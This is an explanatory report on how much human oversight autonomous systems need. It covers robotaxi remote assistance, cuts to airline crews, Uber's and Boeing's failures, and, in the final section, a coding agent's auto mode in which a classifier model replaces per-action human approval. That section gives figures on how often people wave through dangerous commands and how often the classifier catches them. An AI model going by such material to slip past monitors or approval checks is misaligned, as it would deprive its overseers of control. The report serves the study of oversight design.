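Waymo's other figures count against the suspicion that remote staff secretly do much of the driving. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each ride, which is too little time to drive a taxi across a city. If the figures are correct, Waymo's claim that its agents advise and do not drive is believable, although a few seconds of advice can still decide what a car does.

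The companies' standards for staff also vary. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo says it trains these agents on local road rules, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. No other company in the investigation employs remote staff overseas. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. The letters do not include error rates, which would show whether these differences matter.

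### The wrong answer in Austin

Markey's staff doubt the companies' assurance that their software ignores bad advice, because the taxi in Austin stopped by itself but then passed a school bus after an agent wrongly answered "No" to the taxi's query about the bus's signals. The agent's answer in effect wrongly overrode the software.

The two possible causes raised in the report, a slow connection and the lack of an American licence, both seem unlikely. The taxi had been standing there long enough for four cars to pass, so a delay of 150 milliseconds would not have hidden the bus's signals. A missing American licence is unlikely because the agent was in Michigan. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

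The case does show a gap in the companies' assurance. If an agent suggests a path, the software can check it against sensor data and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. An agent's answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the car requests one only when its software is uncertain. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the robotaxi can detect a conflict only if its software has correctly identified the situation.

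Waymo could make such a mistake less likely by requiring a second agent to confirm a "No", while letting a single "Yes" keep the car stopped. This would not catch every error, because the second agent might misread the same pictures, but it would usually add only a few seconds to the wait behind a bus.

Remote staff can also do things the software cannot. After a Waymo taxi hit and slightly injured a student in Santa Monica, an agent in the same Michigan town called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

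### How many cars can one person handle?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". The usual formula is

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Suppose each car needs one minute of help every hour. It runs alone for 59 minutes, so one person can handle 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60 cars. If each car needs a minute of help three times an hour, it runs alone for 19 minutes at a time, and one person can handle only 20.

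The table applies this to a team and fleet the size of Waymo's. The request rates are invented, because Waymo keeps the real ones secret.

| One-minute requests per car per hour (invented) | Cars per agent | Cars that 70 agents can handle | Agents needed for 3,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 4,200 | 50 |
| 1.3 | 46 | About 3,200 | 65 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,400 | 150 |

At one request per car per hour, the agents cope easily. If the requests arrive at random, fewer than 1 in 100 has to wait. At three per car per hour, 150 requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer only 70, so the queue initially grows by about 80 cars a minute. It eventually levels off because waiting cars don't send new requests. By then about 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, are waiting, each for more than 20 minutes.

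The middle row is the most worrying. At 1.3 requests an hour the average wait is still only about 5 seconds, so a manager watching waiting times would think the team was fine, but a further rise in requests of less than 10 per cent would overwhelm it. Large teams are efficient because somebody is nearly always free, but they fail with little warning.

These figures are too pessimistic in counting all 3,000 cars, since some are always parked or charging, but too optimistic in assuming that each car needs help independently of the others.

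### The San Francisco power cut

That assumption failed during a power outage on 20 December 2025. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had few problems with the dark traffic lights in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and response times lengthened. Cars that had requested confirmation waited at the junction until they received it. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

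Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo treated the number of stalled cars as confidential at a hearing on 9 January. Three weeks later the company released some figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by the blackout and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county transport authority, confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

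*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes serious consequences for the city. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a stationary Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late, and another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks its staff were too busy to record them all.

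Waymo's own figures make it less clear that it simply had too few agents. Even if each of the 7,000 or so dark-signal crossings that day had needed a one-minute check, the work would have taken about 117 hours, or about 20 agents over the six hours before the suspension. A worldwide team of 70 might have managed that on top of its other work. The requests therefore probably came in bunches or took a long time to answer, or perhaps only some of the agents had the right certification. There may also have been fewer agents on duty in December than in February, when Waymo gave the figure of 70.

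Cars waiting for help can also create more requests. A car stopped at a junction holds up traffic, and other robotaxis blocked by it may ask for help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems a fair description of the backlog, but the software's fallback was also poor. An empty taxi that stops at a junction may be safe itself, but it can endanger a patient by delaying an ambulance. Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

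Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer requests. In the fan-out formula, this lengthens the time a car can be left alone. It is a sensible fix for power cuts, and probably cheaper than hiring enough staff for the worst evening of the year. It would be less useful in an earthquake, when cars might meet cracked roads, fallen wires and crowds, and send many different requests at once. Extra staff would not help if the cars could not reach them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

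Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which ties the size of the fleet to the number of people who can help it. But cars already on the road still have to leave it. In San Francisco, reports of blocked streets peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

Tesla (2026) told the commission that its ride-hailing cars completed every trip that day. Those cars use driver-assistance software and have a person behind the wheel, who can handle a traffic light that is out without waiting in a queue for remote help. The claim comes from a competitor and is no evidence that Tesla's driverless cars would have done better, but it does show that a fleet loses this ability when it removes its drivers.

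### California's new law

A California bill on remote staff and emergencies, SB 1246, later became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* lists a requirement in the bill that remote drivers work in the United States and hold an American licence.

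An early version of the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs are vastly different. Signal delays do matter far more to someone who is steering, but the jobs differ less in the need to know the rules of the road, because an assistant may have to recognise a school bus's signals too. But a rule against overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake in Austin.

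### Ships without crews

Remote control of ships seems easier in some ways. A cargo ship at 15 knots moves about 4 metres in half a second, which hardly matters when it may need a kilometre or more to stop. Many problems at sea also take minutes to develop. Suppose a ship in open water needs ten minutes of attention every two hours. The formula gives 110 ÷ 10 + 1, so one person could handle 12 ships. In a crowded harbour, a ship might need constant attention, which reduces the fan-out to one. Both examples are invented, but they show why a single ratio of ships to staff would be a bad rule. Storms and tides can also affect several ships at once, so they may need help at the same time.

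Falling back to a safe state is much harder for an uncrewed ship than for a car. A ship in mid-ocean cannot pull over, and if its engine fails, no police officer can climb in and move it. People ashore may understand the problem but have nobody on board to fix it.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships, which are expected to be as safe as conventional ones, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It includes requirements for connectivity and remote operations centres. The code applies even when these ships have a crew on board, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

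The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Talks began in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), so binding rules would take about 14 years. The delay is less worrying than it would be for robotaxis, because few crewless ships are in service and governments can use the trials to improve the rules.

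Under the code, a ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, which avoids an obvious gap in responsibility. But if one master were responsible for several ships and two of them got into trouble at the same time, the master might be blamed for an accident they had no time to prevent. Any limit on the number of ships per master would have to be based on the worst hour the master is likely to face.

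### What companies should disclose

Companies already have most of the information needed to judge whether a few people can support a large fleet. The most useful figures would be:

- requests per vehicle-hour, on average and in the busiest hour of the year
- the share of requests that an agent answers, and the share of answers that change what the car does
- response times, including the slowest 1 per cent
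- the number of agents on duty for each type of request, and the number of cars on the road at the time
- how often agents give wrong answers, and how often the software follows them
- the number, length and location of stops that block traffic.

San Francisco has asked for more detail than Waymo's totals provide, because they don't show whether cars stopped near fire stations or how long they stayed. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. The city thinks it needs such details to plan for disasters, and that seems right.

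May Mobility objects that the numbers are not comparable, which is a good reason for a regulator to define them. Companies might differ, for example, on whether to count a request that the software settles by itself. Waymo's worry about competitors is more serious, because request rates could reveal how its software is improving. To address this, a regulator could receive the detailed records in confidence and publish only the busiest-hour figures. Some secrecy may also be unnecessary, since Waymo called its stoppage figures confidential and then released them within a month.

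Past figures are not enough to answer the question, because the next emergency may be worse. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A drill could provide some of that proof. On a quiet night, a company could have several hundred parked cars send help requests at once, cut off one of its remote centres, and let the city's dispatchers time how long they wait for an answer on the hotline.

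## How designers and regulators have weighed crews against cost

A robotaxi company mostly decides for itself how many remote staff to employ. Airlines have much less freedom over pilots, because regulators set the minimum crew for each type of aircraft. Aviation therefore has a long history of public decisions about whether the savings justify removing a crew member, and some went much better than others.

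### From five people to two

In the late 1940s a long-haul airliner could have five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines dropped radio operators first, once pilots could easily talk to controllers themselves. Navigators followed in the 1960s and 1970s, when airlines fitted equipment that tracked an aircraft's position automatically. Flight engineers, who watched the engines, fuel, hydraulics and electrics, lasted longer, partly because American rules once required one on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Weight is a poor measure of a crew's workload, and in the 1960s the FAA replaced the limit with an assessment of the workload itself.

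By 1980 manufacturers wanted to sell larger aircraft that two people could fly. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, wanted a third person in the cockpit and threatened to stop work. President Reagan's administration appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July 1981 the task force concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, which the FAA had already approved, and that safety did not justify adding a third. It reached the same conclusion about the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310, provided they passed certification.

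Flying has become much safer since then. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's chance of being killed on an airline flight fell 18-fold, from about 1 in 750,000 in 1978–87 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This shows that crews of two can fly airliners very safely. But removing the flight engineer may still have done some harm, which improvements in engines, warning systems and training over the same period could have hidden. Comparing aircraft with two-person and three-person crews does not settle the question either, because those with two-person crews were mostly newer designs.

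Individual accidents provide evidence both for and against larger crews. The DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City had a flight engineer as well as the instructor who came forward to help, so four people shared the work. But in 1972 a crew of three, with a maintenance specialist also in the cockpit, became so absorbed in a landing-gear light that nobody noticed their airliner descending. It crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people.

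The safety record is even weaker evidence for going from two pilots to one. Much of a flight engineer's job was watching instruments, which software can do well. A second pilot also catches the first pilot's mistakes and takes over if the first pilot falls ill.

### One pilot awake

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. Manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, an arrangement the industry calls "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO. Long flights usually carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns resting. The aim was to reduce the need for these extra pilots, according to Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether having one pilot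 on duty during the cruise could be as safe as having two.

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe a trial in September 2024 with nine two-pilot crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain always rested while the other pilot flew alone, so that captains could not make every decision themselves. The captains did not sleep but waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and everyone knew that something would interrupt the rest. When the flying pilot called, the captain returned within a few minutes, but for 15 minutes after the call could only observe and receive a briefing, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking.

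Each crew faced two emergencies. In one, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack, all within 35 minutes. Lisbon was the obvious place to land, but crosswinds closed the airport, and the pilot flying alone received the notice. The checklist did not say clearly whether a sick passenger was a reason to call the captain. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing.

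In the other emergency, on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, a hydraulic system overheated about ten minutes after the captain left. This time the checklist required the flying pilot to call the captain, and all nine pilots did. A second hydraulic system failed as the captain sat down, so the flying pilot had to work through a long list of actions beside a captain who was not supposed to help.

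Pilots rated their own mental workload from 0 to 10 and answered questions that gave a situation awareness score from 4 to 70.

| | Medical emergency | Double hydraulic failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying pilot's workload before the captain resumed duty | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Flying pilot's workload afterwards | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Flying pilot's awareness before the captain resumed duty | 39.0 | 32.8 |
| Flying pilot's awareness afterwards | 44.7 | 37.4 |
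| Captain's awareness while recovering | 49.6 | 46.9 |
| Captain's awareness afterwards | 48.3 | 38.6 |

Most pilots coped easily with the sick passenger. The hydraulic failure was much harder, although ratings varied widely. Two pilots rated their workload while alone as 10, and two rated it as 0. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several said that the A350's automation made the failure manageable and that it would have been harder to handle in an older Airbus.

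Surprisingly, the captains thought they understood the situation better than the pilots who had been there all along. The scoring method may partly explain this. It adds a pilot's understanding to their available attention, then subtracts the demands of the situation. A captain who is only watching faces fewer demands, so they can get a high score even if they know less.

The crews' actions are better evidence. One pilot flying alone chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and realised the mistake only when explaining the plan to the captain. In another crew, the returning captain missed the closure notice and first chose Lisbon. Some captains said the aircraft's displays quickly showed them what had failed, but not what their colleague had already done about it.

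Under the 15-minute rule, the flying pilot had to either decide alone or lose time. "Waiting for 15 minutes is a long time", one first officer said afterwards. In 8 of the 18 flights, the flying pilot picked a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to resume duty, and the crews later changed four of these choices. Others waited, and one of them flew on towards Iceland in the meantime, further from the British airports, despite the aircraft's alert to land as soon as possible.

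Captains started helping early in 11 of the 18 flights, for example by calculating landing distances or joining in the decision. This is understandable with two hydraulic systems gone, but a safety case cannot assume pilots will follow a rule to wait. The early help also means the workload ratings are probably too low for a pilot who really had to manage alone.

Some decisions were still difficult with both pilots back on duty. Three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on the engines' thrust reversers, which still worked. By that calculation, only London, about an hour further away, had a long enough runway. The researchers could not tell whether these crews had wanted an extra margin or had forgotten the reversers.

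Niedermeier and Buch warn that nine crews are too few for statistical analysis. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots on duty throughout, so nobody can say which mistakes an ordinary crew would have avoided. The trial was a good way to find hazards, but it could not show how often they would occur.

A second simulator study let the resting pilots sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, had five crews arrive at three in the morning to fly an Airbus A320 simulator. In three of the crews, the flying pilot had to wake the other after 67 minutes because their destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews dealt with the fire about as quickly as the two whose pilot had been awake for much longer. But one of the three newly woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so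 his colleague did everything. The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice but had trouble recruiting them. With only five crews, the similar speeds are weak evidence that waking a pilot for an emergency is safe.

### EASA's answer

In 2025 EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits. It listed five concerns, which Zon and Roelen explain in more detail.

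- Incapacitation. When pilots in an old simulator study pretended to become subtly ill, their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice. No instrument yet detects everything that a colleague would, such as sweating, odd inputs or incoherent answers.
- Fatigue and drowsiness. In the A320 study, four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
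- Sleep inertia. It can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.
- Cross-checks. A pilot alone has to check their own work, and software can so far do this for only some tasks.
- Physiological needs. The pilot flying alone must stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

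Manufacturers told Zon and Roelen that they were developing systems to help with some of these problems, but gave no details. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well the systems would work, and declined to assume they would work well enough.

EASA has not ruled out smaller crews, but it first wants manufacturers to put the new technology into cockpits that still have two pilots. This "smart cockpit" would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness, detect incapacitation and deal with security threats. EASA would consider reducing crews only if data from normal flights showed that the technology made flying safer. Gilbert points out in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency's safety plan of January 2025 already said that changes to the cockpit would have to come first.

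EASA is preparing for more automation in the meantime. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency's first proposed AI rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, while a concept paper from June 2026 also considers operations in which the person is remote or absent. A product shown at an EASA conference that September helps crews compare options in an emergency. Pilots in the A350 trial had asked for a similar tool to give a pilot flying alone a second opinion on where to land.

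Regulators can also require a second pilot again. Effective 29 September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly several models of Cessna Citation business jet certified for two, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026).

### What each side stood to gain

Manufacturers argue that automation already does most of the flying in the cruise and that one pilot is already sometimes alone at the controls. For example, European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and pilots leave to use the toilet. Longer rests could also leave both pilots fresher for the landing, although Zon and Roelen could not tell whether they would.

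Manufacturers have an interest in reducing crews, since airlines should pay more for an aircraft that needs fewer pilots. But Zon and Roelen found that smaller crews would save airlines little unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they saw no sign that regulators planned to. Without longer shifts, airlines would mostly face extra costs for equipment, procedures and training.

The promised rest and the promised saving also conflict. If an airline uses the new rest periods to do without a third pilot, the two who remain may be no better rested than before. Pilots in the A350 trial also pointed out that if a long flight were legal only because each pilot could rest on the way, interrupting a rest might mean that the flight could not reach its destination within the limits on working hours. A first officer would then have a strong reason not to wake the captain for a passenger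 who was only dizzy, even though being able to wake the captain was the safeguard meant to make the smaller crew acceptable.

Pilots' associations argue that crews are already too tired. The European Cockpit Association surveyed 7,200 airline pilots in summer 2026, and 76.8 per cent said they had had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, AVweb reported. About a quarter said that when they felt too tired or unwell to fly, they flew without reporting it. Only 11.9 per cent trusted their airline's fatigue-reporting system.

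The association represents people whose jobs are at stake, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer its survey. The questions were about fatigue, not flying alone. A manufacturer could even cite the results as a reason to give pilots more rest during the flight. But a microsleep matters much more when the only other pilot is in bed, and a pilot who is afraid to report fatigue before a flight may be no more willing to admit it during one.

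EASA's researchers consulted both sides. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the main participants, along with associations of pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers, but no passengers' group. The subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website and kept them away from public events. EASA did publish the research reports, so outsiders can check its reasoning, but only the regulator represented passengers in the consultation, even though they would have borne much of the risk.

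### Uber's second operator

Uber cut the crew of its test cars by one person per car without needing any regulator's approval. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited one second before responding, a delay that Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The design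 therefore relied on the operator, who was looking at her phone, to prevent a collision.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The operator sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other person mainly recorded what the software did, but could also spot a hazard or notice the operator using a phone. Uber then gave both jobs to the operator, who kept the records on a tablet. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person gave the operator more to do and took away a protection against human error.

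The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and Arizona did not require it to submit a safety plan.

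The NTSB's findings are about the effects of the change, and Uber may have had several reasons for it. But one operator per car lets the same staff test twice as many cars. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it put two people in each car again.

### The 737 MAX and the simulator

Boeing kept two pilots in the 737 MAX but saved money on preparing them to fly it. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In October 2018 a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

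The US House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that one of Boeing's main goals was to let existing 737 pilots move to the MAX without simulator training, which takes time and costs airlines money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if its pilots needed such training. Notes from a 2013 meeting show employees worrying that regulators might demand more training if they described MCAS as a new function. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most MAX pilots did not learn that it existed until after the first crash.

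In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would react within about 4 seconds.

In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The two had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not tell the group, which then approved a computer-based course for pilots. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. According to messages Boeing gave to Congress, Lion Air considered simulator training for its pilots in 2017, but Boeing talked the airline out of it.

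Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes, because the fault lay in software that relied on one sensor. But an honest discussion of training would have drawn attention to MCAS, and someone might then have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. The omission was also strange for a company that prided itself on giving pilots final authority. The FAA eventually required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again. The discount to Southwest would have totalled a few hundred million dollars, while by January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion.

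### Releasing the human step by step

People who build autonomous systems mostly expect to reduce human control gradually. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), from fields including defence, cars, banking, telecoms and aviation. Nearly all said that people currently approve what their AI systems do, and many expected those people to move to watching the systems and intervening when needed. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry thought people should always be in the loop at the start, but said his industry could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

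The consultant had also seen engineers give a $5 million underwater vehicle more independence without repeating its controlled tests. The vehicle avoided three obstacles, then went off course until a fail-safe shut it down. This happened in a test environment and hurt nobody. He concluded only that the engineers should have tested the change first, not that the extra independence was a mistake.

For some machines, no practical amount of testing would be enough to show that they meet their safety targets. A software architect working on driver-assistance systems said his target was 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets that target takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or a thousand cars driving day and night for 34 years. He told Bosch and colleagues that methods for proving safety were two to four steps behind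 what companies were already deploying. His approach was to plan ahead and gather the evidence over the next four or five software releases.

That is a reasonable plan if a person keeps control until the evidence is in, but a company that removes the person at the first release will only get that evidence afterwards. Test results may also not carry over to real use. Preston and colleagues mention an AI tool that beat doctors at classifying skin lesions in pictures like those it had learned from, but did significantly worse on other pictures.

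A defence architect in the interviews gave a different reason for keeping people in control. His country's law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, and he considered this a bigger barrier to removing people than any technical one. He expected the law to change quickly in a war. A bank's engineering lead likewise described human approval as company policy, which the company could presumably change. Governments and companies can lift limits like these without evidence that the machine has improved.

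The interviews are better evidence of what the industry expects than of what is safe. The researchers found many participants through their own contacts, and most were describing their employers' systems. Gradual release can also lead a company to remove most of its oversight without anyone intending it, because each step looks small compared with the one before and the company may never compare the result with where it started.

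### Who has to prove what

The four main decisions differed in who had to produce evidence and who could say no.

| Decision | Who had to show that it was safe | Who could refuse | Evidence before the saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person crews, 1981 | Manufacturers, to the FAA | The FAA; the union could also strike | Workload assessments, and years of flights by smaller two-person jets |
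| One pilot in the cruise, 2025 | Manufacturers, to EASA | EASA | Not enough, so EASA kept two pilots |
| One operator in Uber's cars, 2017 | Nobody outside Uber | Nobody outside Uber | No adequate risk assessment |
| No simulator training for the 737 MAX, 2017 | Boeing, to the FAA | The FAA, but without the facts it needed | Boeing promised the discount years before the FAA reviewed the training |

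Boeing, like the European manufacturers, formally had to satisfy a regulator. The European manufacturers told EASA's researchers little about their new systems, and this counted against their proposal, whereas Boeing kept facts about MCAS from the FAA and got the decision it wanted. A burden of proof works only if the regulator can find out that information is missing and treats that as a reason to refuse.

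Timing matters because companies find it hard to give up a saving they have already promised. Once Boeing had agreed to the discount, any employee who argued for simulator training was arguing for something that would cost the company a lot of money. Regulators could ask companies to disclose contracts like this one, which would at least show them where to look most closely. The European manufacturers may have made plans too, but no airline had yet cut its crews in expectation of approval.

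The people closest to the risk also need a way to refuse. The American pilots' union had one in 1981 and used it to get an independent review, which went against the union. An Uber operator who wanted a colleague in the car had no comparable power. Unions can misuse this power to protect jobs, so it makes sense to let them force a review but not decide its result.

These four cases are well known, and it is easy to find fault with a process after a crash. A strict burden of proof can also do harm, because it protects the existing arrangement even if the alternative is better. If removing a person would save lives, as supporters of driverless cars believe, a regulator should accept less certainty. One-pilot cruising is mainly meant to save money, so waiting for better evidence would mainly delay those savings.

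EASA's plan to try the technology with two pilots still on duty is a good way to get that evidence. Airlines could record each time one pilot corrected the other or noticed the other was drowsy, and check whether the new system had detected the same problem. If it kept missing things that the second pilot caught, manufacturers would find out while flights still had two pilots.

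## How much should software agents do without asking?

EASA can keep requiring a second pilot in the cockpit while it waits for evidence. No regulator sets a minimum number of people to supervise a software agent, and the agent's maker can change how much human approval it needs with an update. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent had been approving its actions one by one. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a second AI model would check the actions instead.

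A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. For example, an agent can fix a faulty website itself instead of explaining how to fix it, as a chatbot would. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so most of the good evidence on supervising agents is about code.

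### One coding task

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for postage, and a developer asks Claude Code to fix it. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. The table shows how the task proceeds in each mode, based on Anthropic's *permission modes* and the August announcement.

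| Step | Manual mode | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the code that calculates postage | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Edit the faulty file | Asks the developer | Goes ahead without a prompt |
| Run the shop's tests | Asks the developer | Goes ahead unless the classifier objects |
| Send the fix to the team's private code store | Asks the developer | Goes ahead if the classifier trusts the destination |
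| Download a program from the web and run it | Asks the developer | Blocked by default |
| Post the shop's code on a public site | Asks the developer | Blocked |

Developers can add rules that allow an action, force a prompt or forbid the action in every mode. They can also answer a prompt with "Yes, don't ask again". For file edits this lasts until the session ends, but for a shell command Anthropic makes it permanent in that project, so a developer can remove a check by answering one prompt too quickly.

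When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

### Why asking about everything fails

Manual mode may be less safe than it looks in the table. A person sees nearly every step, but users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

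Some people get so tired of approval prompts that they switch them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all checks. If an agent doesn't ask before acting and nothing blocks it, people discover a mistake only after it has caused damage.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Asking these testers to approve each command the classifier let through would have raised the share stopped from 89 per cent to just under 90.

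Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer working on a live customer database might read commands more carefully. The share of dangerous commands blocked also leaves out how much harmless work a classifier stops, and one that stops too much will drive people back to the mode without checks. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, but it is unclear how many of those blocks were necessary. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is probably large enough to support the main conclusion that asking people to approve every command is a poor safeguard.

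### The argument against full autonomy

People who think software should never make the final decision worry about replacing the person with a classifier. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) distinguish five levels of agent. At the first level, the AI model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and how to use it. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. They call only the fifth level fully autonomous, and think nobody should build it.

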